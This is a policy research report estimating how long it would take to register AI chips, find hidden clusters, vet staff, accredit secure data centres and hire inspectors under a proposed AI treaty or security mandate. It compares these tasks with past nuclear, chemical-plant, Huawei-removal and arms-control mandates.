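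## How long would it take to find the chips and to staff, inspect and approve the sites?

Monitoring devices and redesigned chips only help at sites the checker knows about, and a secure building needs vetted staff before it can open. A government with the right legal powers could probably get most of its country's AI chips onto a register within about three months, because a few companies own most of them. Finding small or hidden clusters could take two years, and some might never be found. A US security clearance takes about eight months, and getting a first group of newly hired inspectors ready might take a year. Neither should delay a new building if clearances and hiring start early.

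### What owners would have to declare

MIRI has published the most detailed plan for a register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register anything.

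The register would list each cluster's location, its chip types and quantities, serial numbers where available, and the links between the chips. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, which would stop owners from reporting working chips as scrap.

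If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by about 27 per cent in 90 days, so a register updated every 90 days would be missing roughly a fifth of it just before each update. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by tracking new chips from the factory until they are installed at a declared site.

The law also has to say who makes the declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some sites belong jointly to an AI company, a developer and outside investors. The company that operates the building is probably the best choice, because its staff can go and count the racks.

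### How much outsiders already know

By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located the sites of frontier AI chips equivalent to 5.2 million H100s, or 26 per cent of a world total of 20.2 million, according to its analysis *Largest AI Data Center*. The total is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably well below 20.2 million. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located 15 per cent of 20.2 million chips, but Epoch AI had calculated that share in November 2025, from 13 US sites and a world total of about 15 million H100-equivalents.

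By September, Epoch AI had covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power across 86 sites, and its latest count is 99 sites. This private research group has roughly tripled its coverage in ten months using only public sources. A government that could also demand sales records should be able to go faster.

Owners are easier to identify than sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. It put another 1.1 million in a general category for China and 3.4 million under "other", which includes some smaller companies it knows about. According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Declarations from these five, which all have to obey US law, would therefore cover most of it. They already keep inventories of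 such expensive equipment, so they should be able to produce a first list within a few weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit isn't firm, because Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China.

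### Where the search gets hard

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size.

The smaller a site is, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't show for certain that a site is a data centre either, because a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill could also draw a steady 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000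 H100-equivalents.

Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more months of satellite searches would add little. Investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants, and interviews with cooling engineers and other technicians. How long that takes depends mostly on whether people are willing to share what they know.

### MIRI's timetable

Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could train a dangerous model fastest. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each stage would take to reach that limit.

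| Stage | Clusters covered, in H100-equivalents | What should have happened | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry into force | Over 1,000 | Authorities already track them and prepare sites to receive chips | 12 days |
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Monitoring begins, usually with the chips left in place | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Authorities have located and begun monitoring them | 12 days |
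| Day 100 | Over 100 | All are under monitoring, and clusters below 1,000 are moving to secured sites | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | Every covered cluster is under monitoring | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at or just before the point when the smallest cluster in that stage could finish a banned run. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would need less than three hours, so even monitoring from the first day could be too late unless inspectors were already there.

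The day counts are best read as illustrations. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared site, but the staged plan allows two years for the smallest ones. In their notes on the text, Scher and colleagues also suggest a slower start, with 10 days for clusters over 100,000 and another 30 days for those over 10,000.

### What the timetable assumes

The first day of the plan comes after a long period of preparation, during which governments would track the large clusters, train staff, and install cameras and bandwidth limiters at the sites due to receive chips. AI companies that expected the treaty might also install some of the equipment. Scher and colleagues don't say how long this preparation would take.

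They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both come to see advanced AI as a threat to their survival, and that nearly all other countries then join or give in to pressure. It also assumes that this fear would make people willing to report hidden chips. If a government signed reluctantly, its officials might search slowly, and the later stages would be affected most because they depend on local police work and informants.

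Moving the small clusters by day 100 looks like the hardest step. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100-equivalents need. If one in ten held a cluster that had to move, crews would have to empty 11 to 33 sites a day between day 10 and day 100. If those clusters averaged 0.3 megawatts each, they would need 300 to 900 megawatts of spare capacity elsewhere. Even xAI took eight months to get its first 239 megawatts running at Colossus 2. Governments would need to have the space ready in advance, or leave many of the chips switched off in guarded warehouses.

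Suspected cheating could also take longer to resolve than the plan suggests. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's executive council. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty would also limit such inspections to 20 per country each year, though the council could raise the limit. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also keep using their own intelligence services.

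### How long US security clearances take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations for the US government. According to the jobs site ClearanceJobs, DCSA officials recently told an advisory committee that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average. It takes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

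Other official figures look much better because they measure something else.

| What the figure covers | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees, whole process, all cases | 243 | 197 |
| Whole government, whole process, report for late 2025 | 205 | 92 or 104 |
| DCSA investigation only, fastest 90 per cent of cases, spring 2026 | 60 | 40 |

The last row comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which counts each kind of clearance within a broader risk category. Jones points out in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council published two different figures for Secret clearances in the same quarter without explaining the change. A GAO review in December 2025 found that 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to a job-board article, *What DCSA Actually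 Does*. The 243-day figure is the most useful for planning a data centre because it covers the right applicants and includes the slow cases.

Eight months is short compared with the 22 to 34 months a secure building might take, so a company could clear its permanent staff during construction. It would have to start clearing the builders earlier.

Queues could grow if many companies applied at once. DCSA's backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. One project the size of Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2,000 builders to vet, would add about 1 per cent to the backlog, but ten such projects would add 13 per cent. GAO has found that agencies already miss their time goals for nearly every phase of the process.

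Companies can save time by hiring people who already have a clearance. The Pentagon takes about two days to accept an existing clearance when a worker moves between its organisations. DCSA continuously monitors about 984,000 industry employees. About 80 per cent of federal workers undergoing vetting can start work on a preliminary decision. Starting early would help less at an SL5 site, where anyone without full approval would need a constant escort.

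### Private vetting and foreign staff

Companies generally cannot get clearances for their staff without a classified contract. The draft SL5 standard therefore replaces clearances with a private system of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people who look after model weights. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's SF-86, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. The two highest levels also require interviews with the employee and people who know them.

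The restrictions increase with each level. Employees at SenL-3 have to report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 have to announce their travel, and those at SenL-5 accept limits on where they can work afterwards. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The draft doesn't specify how long the first check takes. One to three months seems plausible for the upper levels because there is no government queue, but a company would need many people at SenL-5. Two of them have to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Running one Red Zone around the clock would therefore take 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. A campus with eight separate Red Zones would need more than 70 employees just to meet this rule.

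Thiergart argued in May 2025 that US clearance is too slow for the AI industry, which has many foreign technical staff in hard-to-fill positions. For foreign staff, eligibility matters more than speed, because clearances are generally open only to US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a count that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. Many may since have become citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance may be smaller.

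The objection about speed is stronger for researchers than for guards and technicians. A company can hire site staff a year before the building opens, but it can't easily do without its best researchers for eight months while the government checks them. Private vetting would let them keep working, though it can miss things that only an intelligence service would know. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help.

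In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, and listed help with vetting staff as one option. Government vetting could also avoid a problem in California, where most leading AI companies are based. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate someone, state law lets that person request a copy of the report. A company looking for links to a foreign intelligence service would not want to disclose its findings, but a government agency could keep the details and give the company only a recommendation.

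The government can also cut off foreign staff's access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The company could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June. If a security mandate included a similar rule, each affected employee could need an individual licence and would be barred from the controlled work until it arrived.

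### Approving a finished site

The US government does not appear to publish average times for accrediting secure rooms under ICD 705 or for authorisation at FedRAMP High, its strictest level for cloud services that handle unclassified information. The six months in the invented schedule is therefore an assumption. A hall with thousands of racks would also be far larger than the rooms that ICD 705 accreditors usually assess.

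The draft SL5 standard has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site, and that person could sign within days of the final tests. But every month of delay would cost the company money, so they would be under great pressure to approve the site. A government that had passed a mandate to stop theft by foreign states would probably want its own accreditors.

Government accreditors could still shorten the wait by visiting during construction. They could check the shielding before pipes and racks cover it, and approve each building separately. The final step might then take one to three months.

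Companies that already sell secure cloud services to the government would have a head start, because they could reuse much of their existing compliance evidence. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the complete SL5 standard on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that handle Secret information, which include the FedRAMP High requirements.

### How many inspectors

Suppose a team of four inspectors visits each site every three months, and each visit takes two weeks including travel and reports. A team that works 40 weeks a year can make 20 visits, which is enough for five sites. Epoch AI's 99 sites would then need 20 teams, or about 80 inspectors, and the first round of visits would take about ten weeks.

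Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous access to the chips, rather than only visits, because today's chips cannot be trusted to report on themselves. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times would take about ten per site, allowing for holidays and illness.

| Sites | Number | Inspectors for quarterly visits | Inspectors for a constant presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres that Epoch AI lists | 99 | 80 | 990 |
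| All data centres above 10 megawatts, low estimate | 335 | 270 | 3,350 |
| All data centres above 10 megawatts, high estimate | 1,325 | 1,060 | 13,250 |

The two lower rows use the 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. That estimate includes data centres without AI chips, which inspectors could drop from the list after one visit, but it probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, and the industry has grown a lot since. Sending two inspectors for two days a year to each of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would take another 200 to 600 people.

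A domestic security mandate would need far fewer inspectors. Two teams could visit ten secure US sites every quarter. The first day of MIRI's proposal would be much more demanding, because it calls for staff at every large site at once. Police or soldiers could guard the doors to stop anyone from removing chips, but governments would have to train specialists beforehand.

New recruits might need nine to twelve months before they could start, including about eight for a security clearance, and could do much of their training while they wait for it. Cleared staff borrowed from other agencies could start within weeks. People who understand AI clusters well enough to notice something wrong would be harder to find, because AI companies want to hire them too.

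### What can start before a law

Governments could do much of this work now. Scher and colleagues recommend mapping the world's AI chips, training people in verification and running trial projects with satellite data. Governments would need new powers mostly for steps involving owners who don't want to cooperate.

| Step | Possible before a law? | Power needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Map large sites from satellite images and permits | Yes | None |
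| Collect declarations from owners | If they volunteer | A duty to declare, with penalties |
| Trace chips through sales | Partly, through export records | A right to demand sellers' records |
| Train inspectors and make trial visits | Yes, with funding and the owner's consent | A right to enter without consent |
| Vet AI companies' staff | Yes, within state law | An exemption from state disclosure rules, unless the government does the checks |
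| Protect informants | Only under existing laws | A law that overrides confidentiality agreements |
| Move chips or switch them off | If the owner agrees | A power to order it, probably with compensation |

Legal disputes over taking private chips would probably last longest in the United States, where the constitution requires fair compensation when the government seizes property for public use. Scher and colleagues would avoid most seizures by letting companies keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, under monitoring. Chips from small clusters would be moved, but their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could also offer to buy chips or subsidise electricity at the new site, and could have a budget for this ready before the treaty takes effect.

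## How long did earlier security and monitoring mandates take to meet?

Governments have ordered private owners to secure existing sites several times since 2001, and rival states have opened weapons sites to each other's inspectors. US nuclear plants met a tougher security standard within 18 months, but US chemical plants waited eight years for regulators to approve most of their security plans. AI data centres are closer in number to the nuclear plants, but they have no settled standard, and the lack of one was one of the main causes of the chemical plants' delay.

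| Mandate | Who had to comply | Start | Original deadline | When most complied | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US nuclear plant order | 65 sites | February 2002 | August 2002 | All, confirmed by December 2003 | Little delay |
| New threat standard for US nuclear plants | 65 sites | April 2003 | October 2004 | October 2004 | Little delay, but testing took years longer |
| US chemical plant rules | About 3,500 sites | April 2007 | Usually 6 to 12 months after approval of a site's plan | Most plans approved by April 2015, compliance later | Slow reviews |
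| Removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from US networks | 126 projects by smaller carriers | March 2020 | One year after the first payment | Not yet: 42% by June 2026 | Missing money, then missing parts |
| Removal of Huawei equipment from UK networks | 35 operators | July 2020 | January 2023 for the core, end of 2027 for all 5G | No public count | Old 2G and 3G services, supply problems |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet missiles) | Well over 100 sites | Signed December 1987, in force June 1988 | August 1988 for first inspections, June 1991 for destruction | On time | None |
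| Chemical Weapons Convention | 87 states at the start | Signed January 1993, in force April 1997 | April 2007 for destruction | First inspections June 1997, last declared stockpile destroyed July 2023 | Ratification, then permits and cost |

### Nuclear plants after 2001

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had required US nuclear plants to prepare for a defined level of attack since 1977, so it already had rules and inspectors to use after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It advised owners in October 2001 to add guards, and in February 2002 it ordered them to adopt a longer list of measures by the end of August. Wells (2004), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a statement to Congress from its audit office GAO, reports that inspectors found every plant in compliance but did not finish checking until December 2003.

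The next order, in April 2003, was harder to meet. The NRC raised its "design basis threat", which sets the number, training and weapons of the attackers a plant must be able to fight off. Owners had 18 months to write new security plans and carry them out. The industry trade body announced that all 103 plants had done so, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear plants meet deadline for security improvements* (2004). GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) gives an industry figure of over $1.2 billion for owners' security spending since the attacks, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

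Much of this work involved barriers, detection equipment and guards. The estimate for adding locks, fences and guards to a running data centre was 3 to 12 months. Judging by the nuclear plants, that estimate seems about right for a first set of measures but too short for a demanding set.

Meeting the deadline did not prove that the plants were secure. The NRC reviewed the new plans in six months, mostly on paper, and Wells found that they often left out where the guards would stand and how long they would take to get into position. Mock attacks were a better test, but by November 2005 the NRC had run them at only 20 of the 65 sites, and it expected to finish in 2007. At one of the tested sites, GAO's auditors thought the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". The job took 18 months if measured by when the plans were completed, or about four years if measured by when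 all the sites were due to have been tested.

Writing the standard also took a long time. The NRC issued its new threat standard 19 months after the attacks, and the Energy Department took almost two years to write one for its own nuclear sites, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. Both agencies started from an existing standard and treated the matter as urgent, so the 12 months that the invented schedule allowed for a data centre rule look optimistic.

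### Chemical plants and the review queue

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published security rules for chemical plants in April 2007. Its new office had to sort about 40,000 facilities by risk, then review each high-risk facility's security plan and inspect the site before approving the plan. According to an internal memo leaked to the press, the office had not approved any plans by November 2011.

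GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) describes several problems with how DHS reviewed owners' plans. The rules set 18 broad goals and let each owner choose how to meet them, but DHS hadn't told its reviewers how to judge the result, so they treated the goals as a checklist. Under a revised process, each plan passed through a series of specialists to a single quality reviewer, who became a bottleneck. The office also struggled to hire people with the right skills.

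In July 2012 DHS switched to teams that reviewed all parts of a plan at the same time. It expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month, and GAO calculated that at that rate the 3,120 plans in the queue would take seven to nine years. But by 2015 DHS was approving 80 to 100 a month, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated that the last 900 or so would take 9 to 12 months. In 2018 GAO reported that DHS had cleared the backlog.

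DHS sped up partly by letting inspectors help owners correct their plans during visits, and by reusing documents when one company owned several plants. About 600 plants also dropped out of the programme. If a new AI regulator approved very few sites in its first year, a forecast based on that pace could be several years too long.

A plant could still be insecure after its plan was approved. Of the first 69 plants whose inspection reports were complete, 34 had missed at least one deadline in their approved plans. DHS could fine a plant up to $25,000 a day for ignoring an order, but by 2015 it had chosen to work with owners case by case instead. Inspections became routine only later. DHS had completed 3,553 by May 2018, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Responders Need More Data on CFATS Facilities' Inventories* (2018).

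Owners also often submitted wrong information. Plants with toxic chemicals had to report how far a dangerous cloud could spread, and GAO estimated that at least 44 per cent of them got the distance wrong. Some overstated it and others understated it, which suggests that many of the errors were mistakes, not attempts to cheat. A register of AI chips would have a similar problem, so the regulator would need time to check the owners' lists.

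Ports were much quicker. Chemical Facility Security News (2012) quotes a House committee that criticised DHS for slow progress with chemical plants and cited the Coast Guard as a better example. Under a 2002 law, vulnerability assessments and security plans for ships and port facilities were completed in less than two years. Like the NRC, the Coast Guard already knew the sites it had to regulate.

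The chemical programme eventually worked, but Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that the agency could then no longer inspect plants or enforce their security plans. A data centre mandate with an expiry date would give owners a reason to delay expensive work in case the rule lapsed first.

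### Replacing Huawei equipment in the United States

A US law of March 2020 set up a programme to pay smaller carriers to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Each carrier had to finish within a year of receiving its money but could ask for up to six more months, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *FCC Grants Batch of Reimbursement Program Completion Deadline Extension Requests* (2023).

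Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion. Congress did not authorise a loan for the $3.08 billion shortfall until December 2024. The FCC, the telecoms regulator, began paying out the extra money on 8 May 2025 and gave most carriers a new deadline one year later. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) says that carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects by 15 June 2026. By then, a government spectrum auction had raised more than enough to repay the loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Lending the money in 2021 might have saved several years.

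Even with full funding, more than half of the projects took more than a year. About 35 per cent of the carriers that filed the latest progress reports had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier. Fewer blamed a lack of workers, bad weather or slow permits. A data centre retrofit would also need equipment, workers and permits, so the estimate of 12 to 24 months for shielding a building could be too low if workers or parts ran short.

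### Two arms control treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. It came into force on 1 June 1988, and inspectors began work a month later. By the end of August they had visited the declared sites to check the initial missile counts. The two countries destroyed the last of nearly 2,700 missiles in 1991, within the three-year limit.

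The inspectors were ready because the United States had set up an inspection agency in January 1988, soon after the treaty was signed. The treaty also listed the sites and the number of missiles at each, so teams knew where to go and what to count. US inspectors were stationed at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk from July 1988, but their X-ray scanner for large containers did not start operating until early 1990. Until then, they relied on measurements and visual checks.

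The INF case is encouraging for the first stages of MIRI's proposed timetable, when inspectors would start with the largest AI sites. Epoch AI has located 99 data centres, roughly as many as there were INF sites. But the INF inspectors had several months to prepare after the signing. They also did not have to search for thousands of small, undeclared sites, so the case gives no support to the later stages of MIRI's plan.

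The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to start because it needed 65 ratifications. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. A preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors during the wait, so training did not delay the first inspections, which took place in June 1997.

Destroying the weapons took longest. The convention allowed ten years, but the United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. It had to build special plants, and it faced local opposition to incineration, long permit processes and rising costs. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could similarly be counting chips long before owners finish rebuilding their sites.

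### How AI data centres compare

Having few sites helped the nuclear plants and the INF inspectors, and AI has few large sites too. Five US companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator would deal with few owners. This advantage would disappear if the mandate covered every cluster above 16 H100s.

Standards for AI are less developed than they were for the NRC's mandate or the INF Treaty. The NRC could revise an existing rule, and the treaty set out its inspection procedures in advance. For AI data centres, NIST has not yet written security levels, and the SL5 draft is only at version 0.1. A regulator that started with broad goals could repeat the early years of the chemical programme.

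From June 2015, DHS let lower-risk chemical plants adopt a fixed list of security measures, which gave them less choice but made their plans quicker to process (GAO, 2018). An AI regulator could similarly approve a standard building design once and then check only whether each new building followed it. This would suit a campus of identical buildings like Abilene.

Without something like this, approval could easily take longer than the six months in the invented schedule. In 2013 DHS estimated that it would need about six months to approve a good plan, and up to 20 months if it had to send the plan back. With a 20-month approval, the site in the schedule would open after 64 months instead of 50, even with the early grid application.

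AI companies' clearest advantage is money. One per cent of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt site would be $440 million, about 24 times what the nuclear industry spent per site. AI companies also wouldn't have to wait for Congress to pay them back, as the rural carriers did. They would worry more about lost time than about the cost.

Getting equipment could be a bigger problem than in any of the domestic cases. The carriers had to wait for replacement equipment, but other suppliers already made it. Some of the chips and shielded racks that SL5 calls for may not exist yet, so even rich owners might have to wait.

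Penalties also have to be large enough to matter to such owners. A 100-megawatt AI site could earn more than $6 million a day. The maximum fine for a chemical plant, $25,000 a day, would be less than 0.4 per cent of that revenue, and many owners would simply pay it. The UK can fine telecoms operators up to 10 per cent of turnover, which would be a serious threat to an AI company. No public record shows which operators complied, so it is hard to judge how well the threat of fines has worked. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply from the UK telecoms regulator, states that Ofcom holds no list of breaches and refers the enquirer to the ministry.

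The strongest penalty is to stop a site from operating, as the NRC can do by withholding a licence. A government might hesitate to use that power on data centres that many businesses depend on. It would be easier to refuse a new site permission to open than to close one already serving customers.

### Where the comparison fails

The number of nuclear plants barely changed while owners upgraded them. If AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, it will more than quadruple in the 18 months the nuclear upgrade took, and sites that were open at the start will hold less than a quarter of the total. A regulator that focused on existing sites, as the NRC did, would miss most of the computing power.

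SL5 is also meant to stop attackers that the nuclear rules exclude. NRC rules do not require a plant to defend itself against an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, and the NRC left defence against air attacks to others. GAO found that, after the industry objected, the NRC's staff also removed some weapons from the draft threat that plants would have to defend against, although officials attributed this to further analysis. None of the domestic cases required private owners to withstand a top-priority operation by a major state, so they probably understate how long SL5 would take.

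The nuclear upgrade also had strong political support after terrorist attacks on the country. The chemical plant rules arose from the same concern about terrorism, but they came five and a half years after the attacks and took far longer to work. A data centre mandate passed without a crisis might have trouble getting staff and attention, as the chemical plant rules did.

### Phased deadlines in the UK

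The UK government's July 2020 announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, gave operators until the end of 2020 to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and until the end of 2027 to remove it. Legal notices in October 2022 added interim deadlines, requiring operators to remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by January 2023 and from the core, the central part of the network, by the end of 2023.

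The original deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the network core was January 2023. According to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the UK government delayed this deadline by 11 months, and another by three, because a few operators might otherwise have had network outages. It kept eight other interim deadlines and the final one. Because the deadlines were separate, the government could allow more time for the hardest jobs without delaying everything else.

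BT, one of the largest operators, still missed the new date for the core. It had moved more than 99 per cent of the traffic, according to Digital Watch's *BT fails deadline for Huawei equipment removal*, and Mobile World Live reports that only 2G and 3G services were left. Owners of AI data centres could have similar trouble with old management software that a few important programs still need. Because an attacker may need only one way in, the last 1 per cent can still matter a lot for security.

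The UK also prevented a rush to buy before its ban. The *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* came almost two years after 31 December 2020 but immediately barred operators from using Huawei 5G equipment bought after that date, so they gained nothing by stocking up in the meantime. A data centre mandate could likewise treat every site that breaks ground after the announcement as new. Otherwise, companies might start dozens of projects early to qualify for easier rules.

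An early ban on non-compliant new sites would be much harder for AI companies to meet than the UK's ban on new purchases was for phone companies. Phone companies could switch to another supplier within months, but a first secure AI building might take 22 to 34 months. A full ban would therefore stop new sites from opening for two or three years. A better first stage might cover only the features that are hard to add later, such as land, walls and cable routes, and set later deadlines for shielded racks and new chips.

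### Priorities, extensions and exemptions

A regulator can get important sites approved sooner by reviewing them first. Of the chemical plants with a final risk rating, 117 were in the highest of the four tiers. At 30 to 40 approvals a month, DHS could have approved all of them in three or four months, whereas GAO expected the whole queue to take seven to nine years. An AI regulator could start with the few sites that hold the most capable models. It would have to rate the sites carefully, since DHS discovered in 2011 that faulty data had put some plants in the wrong tier.

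DHS also approved plans with conditions. It hadn't decided how plants should check staff for links to terrorists, so it approved the rest of each plan and left that part for later. This got inspectors into the plants sooner. Conditional approval would be riskier at an AI data centre, where an unvetted employee could copy the model weights before the regulator settled the last requirement.

Extensions need clear conditions, or the deadline has little effect. The FCC requires carriers to prove that a delay was not their fault, and it refused two requests in March 2026. One applicant had blamed the worldwide shortage of memory chips without explaining how it had stopped the work (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*). In May, the FCC granted other requests on condition that the carriers report their progress in more detail (FCC, *Protecting Against National Security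 Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, 2026). Still, it extended 26 deadlines in May and four more in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). With so many projects running late, the original one-year deadline was probably unrealistic.

Industry can also win more time before a rule takes effect. When the UK revised its wider telecoms security code in 2026, companies asked that no new measures apply before 31 March 2030. *Telecoms security and resilience*, an update from the industry's trade body, techUK, reports that the government moved many of the dates to December 2029, only three months earlier than companies had asked. AI companies have at least as much influence, so a forecast should allow for the deadline being pushed back during consultation.

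Early milestones can show whether a distant deadline is realistic. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years and all of them within ten. Russia missed both deadlines. A data centre mandate could require signed construction contracts after one year and a finished test building after three, so that a regulator would learn early which owners were falling behind.

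Exempting existing sites would weaken a mandate less in AI than in the other cases, because those sites quickly become a small part of the total. The exemption could be safe under a security mandate if owners kept their most valuable models out of the exempt sites, but it would be dangerous under a verification mandate, because nobody would be checking the millions of chips still there.
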